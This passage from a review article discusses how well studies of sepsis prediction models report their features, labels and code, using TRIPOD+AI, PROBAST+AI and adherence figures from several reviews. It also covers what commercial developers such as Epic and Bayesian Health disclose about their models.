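| Code | Code for the label, the features and the evaluation, with software and vocabulary versions | 18f |
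| Live use | What the system does when an input is missing or implausible | 27a |

With little extra work, a team could also publish the number of patients with a value, the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles for every feature. Johnson and colleagues had little more than patient counts and death rates to check their rebuilt groups against, and ten of the 38 experiments had no published death rate. With statistics for each feature, someone rebuilding the set can see which feature is wrong and often why. For example, a median lactate nine times too high points to a unit error.

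Johnson and colleagues consider open code the simplest and most effective way to allow exact reproduction, because it shows exactly how each reading was handled, which prose can leave ambiguous. But Pollard and colleagues note that shared code often lacks the information needed to run it. Typical gaps are the software it depends on, how the files fit together, the licence, any tests and a permanent archive. They are developing a checklist, TRIPOD-Code, through a review of existing code, a survey of at least 200 invited experts and a consensus meeting. They also suggest that teams who can't share patient data provide demonstration or synthetic data, so that others can at least run the code.

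Unlike a written specification, code is specific to one database, and a reader may not be able to tell which lines reflect a clinical decision and which only a quirk of the files. The Amsterdam line that ignores cefotaxime, for example, looks arbitrary without its clinical reason. A team that wants others to rebuild its model at a new hospital needs to publish both the code and a written specification.

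### How PROBAST+AI judges features and labels

A complete description may reveal a flawed study. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide the companion tool for judging the study itself. An assessor answers 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it evaluated the model, in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The questions on predictors and outcome are the same in both parts. These are the eight questions in shortened form, with examples from sepsis that would probably earn a "no":

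| Question | Sepsis example |
|---|---|
| 2.1 Did the team define and assess predictors similarly for everyone? | Blood pressure comes from an arterial line in some patients and a cuff in others |
| 2.2 Was any preprocessing similar for everyone? | The team fills gaps with the last value at one hospital and the average at another |
| 2.3 Did assessors measure predictors without knowing the outcome? | A nurse scores consciousness after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis |
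| 2.4 Were the predictors available when the model would be used? | The model uses diagnostic codes that the hospital assigns after discharge |
| 3.1 Was the outcome definition appropriate? | A billing code for sepsis, with no onset time |
| 3.2 Was the outcome definition similar for everyone? | Cultures and antibiotics establish infection in one database, antibiotics alone in another |
| 3.3 Did the team assess the outcome without using predictor data? | Creatinine is a feature and also raises the SOFA score |
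| 3.4 Was the time between predictors and outcome appropriate? | The features come from the same 24 hours as the label |

The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information and, for some questions, not applicable. The assessor then rates the whole domain as low, high or unclear and records the reasons. A "no" suggests a possible problem but doesn't automatically make the rating high. The assessor combines the four domain ratings into an overall rating.

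Assessors rate their concern about the model's quality for the development part and the risk of bias for the evaluation part. Risk of bias here means the risk that the reported performance is systematically higher or lower than the true performance. Moons and colleagues separate the two ratings because a good study can test a poor model. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a plausible example. An assessor would probably have high concern about its development, because of its order features and onset rule, and still find Kamran and colleagues' evaluation of it sound.

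Question 3.3 is hard to apply to sepsis models. Taken literally, any model that uses platelets, creatinine or blood pressure to predict a Sepsis-3 label gets a "no", which covers most models with laboratory values. One assessor may rate the domain high for that reason, while another may decide that a six-hour horizon keeps the overlap small and rate it low. A PROBAST+AI rating for a sepsis model is therefore much more useful when the assessor gives reasons. The ablation without label components, described earlier, would give the assessor a number to base the rating on.

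PROBAST+AI also has a separate rating for applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match what the assessor needs. This rating is the most relevant to comparing models, because a model with a SEP-1 label can have a low risk of bias and still be the wrong comparison for a model with a Sepsis-3 label.

### How closely papers follow the guidance

Zhang's team scored 36 studies of sepsis models in emergency departments against the 52 subitems of TRIPOD+AI, with a yes or no for each. Nearly all the studies described their data sources, eligibility rules and outcome, and most defined their predictors. The scores were much lower for what a rebuild requires, as Zhang and colleagues report:

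| Reported in the paper | Studies out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Differences between training and evaluation data | 16 (44%) |
| Treatments that could affect the prediction | 7 (19%) |
| Availability of the data | 4 (11%) |
| Availability of the code | 4 (11%) |
| How to handle poor input data in use | 2 (6%) |
| Full model, in enough detail to reconstruct it | 1 (3%) |

The studies date from 2019 onwards, and the search ended in November 2024, seven months after TRIPOD+AI appeared. Most of the studies therefore could not have followed the guideline, so the scores are better treated as a baseline than as a measure of its effect.

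Code sharing has been similarly rare elsewhere, with code shared for 3 of the 28 papers that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt and 2 of the 22 sepsis studies in Moor's 2021 review. The rate is higher in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, a 2026 review of models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and measurements, where 34 of 86 studies (40%) had public code. Only two of those 86 studies reported following TRIPOD and one TRIPOD+AI, so sharing code and following a reporting checklist seem to be largely separate habits.

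A study's total reporting score is a poor guide to whether others could rebuild its model. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of models for tears in the body's main artery, found that studies met 78.7% of the TRIPOD reporting items overall, but only 37.5% of studies defined their predictors and 27.5% gave the full model. Items that every study reported, such as the title, study dates and setting, raised the average.

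Completing a reporting checklist doesn't guarantee detail either. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* scored 140 studies and found a median adherence of 57%. The only study that had published a completed checklist scored 52%. One study proves little, but it shows that authors and independent assessors can disagree about what counts as reported.

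Reporting scores are also hard to compare when they come from different checklists. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, machine learning studies met 28% of the items on average and conventional studies met 38%. But the reviewers scored the machine learning studies on TRIPOD+AI and the conventional studies on the older TRIPOD, so part of the gap may come from the difference in checklists.

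A shared scoring tool should reduce such problems. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, published online in December 2025) splits the guideline into 136 elements with scoring rules, some of them automated. It has separate forms for developing a model, evaluating one, and doing both. The additional elements let scorers give partial credit, instead of a simple yes, to a paper that defines its predictors but omits when staff measured them. Zhang's scores come from the team's own yes-or-no form, so they could not be compared directly with scores from a later sepsis review that used the new tool to measure progress.

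Even a perfect reporting score does not remove the differences between studies. Huang and colleagues released the processing pipeline for the MIMIC-Sepsis benchmark partly in response to earlier pipelines that nobody could reproduce. Their description is clear enough for readers to see that the infection rule is looser than the usual one, and that the results should not be compared directly with those of a study that used the usual rule. To get comparable results, somebody has to run one study's model under the other study's infection rule, which good reporting makes possible.

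"Reproducibility" can also mean that a finished model works at a new site. Valan and colleagues call their test of Sepsis Watch in Ohio a reproducibility study, although they did not test whether another team could rebuild the model.

### What commercial developers can disclose

A company can follow item 22 of TRIPOD+AI by stating that its model is proprietary. That is honest, but readers still won't know what inputs the model uses. The makers of the Sepsis ImmunoScore published their full list of inputs, while Epic promises openness to its customers, which leaves out researchers at hospitals that don't use its software.

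Regulatory clearance alone does not show that outsiders could list a model's features or rebuild it. In May 2026 the American company Bayesian Health announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. The company says that this is the first cleared system to monitor every hospital patient continuously, that such tools were previously outside the agency's oversight, and that earlier cleared products need a clinician to suspect sepsis first. The clearance is a 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It does not assess how well a scientific paper describes the device.

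The announcement describes the inputs only as all types of data. It reports a sensitivity of 82% from a 2022 study of 764,707 hospital encounters, in which physicians confirmed one in three alerts. Anyone citing these figures for the cleared product should first check whether its features have changed since 2022, as COMPOSER's did under the same name.

Companies could disclose much more without revealing their formulas. The variables, their windows, the rule for missing values, the training label and the version date would be enough for a reader to judge whether two results are comparable. A company that regards its derived features as its product could publish the recorded variables, keep the calculations private, and let independent teams send test records to the software and receive scores, a form of access that item 22 mentions. Those teams could run the system and its competitors on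 the same patients, and blank out one input at a time to see how much the scores depend on it. Only the company could retrain the model without that input, so it would have to run and publish the ablation itself.
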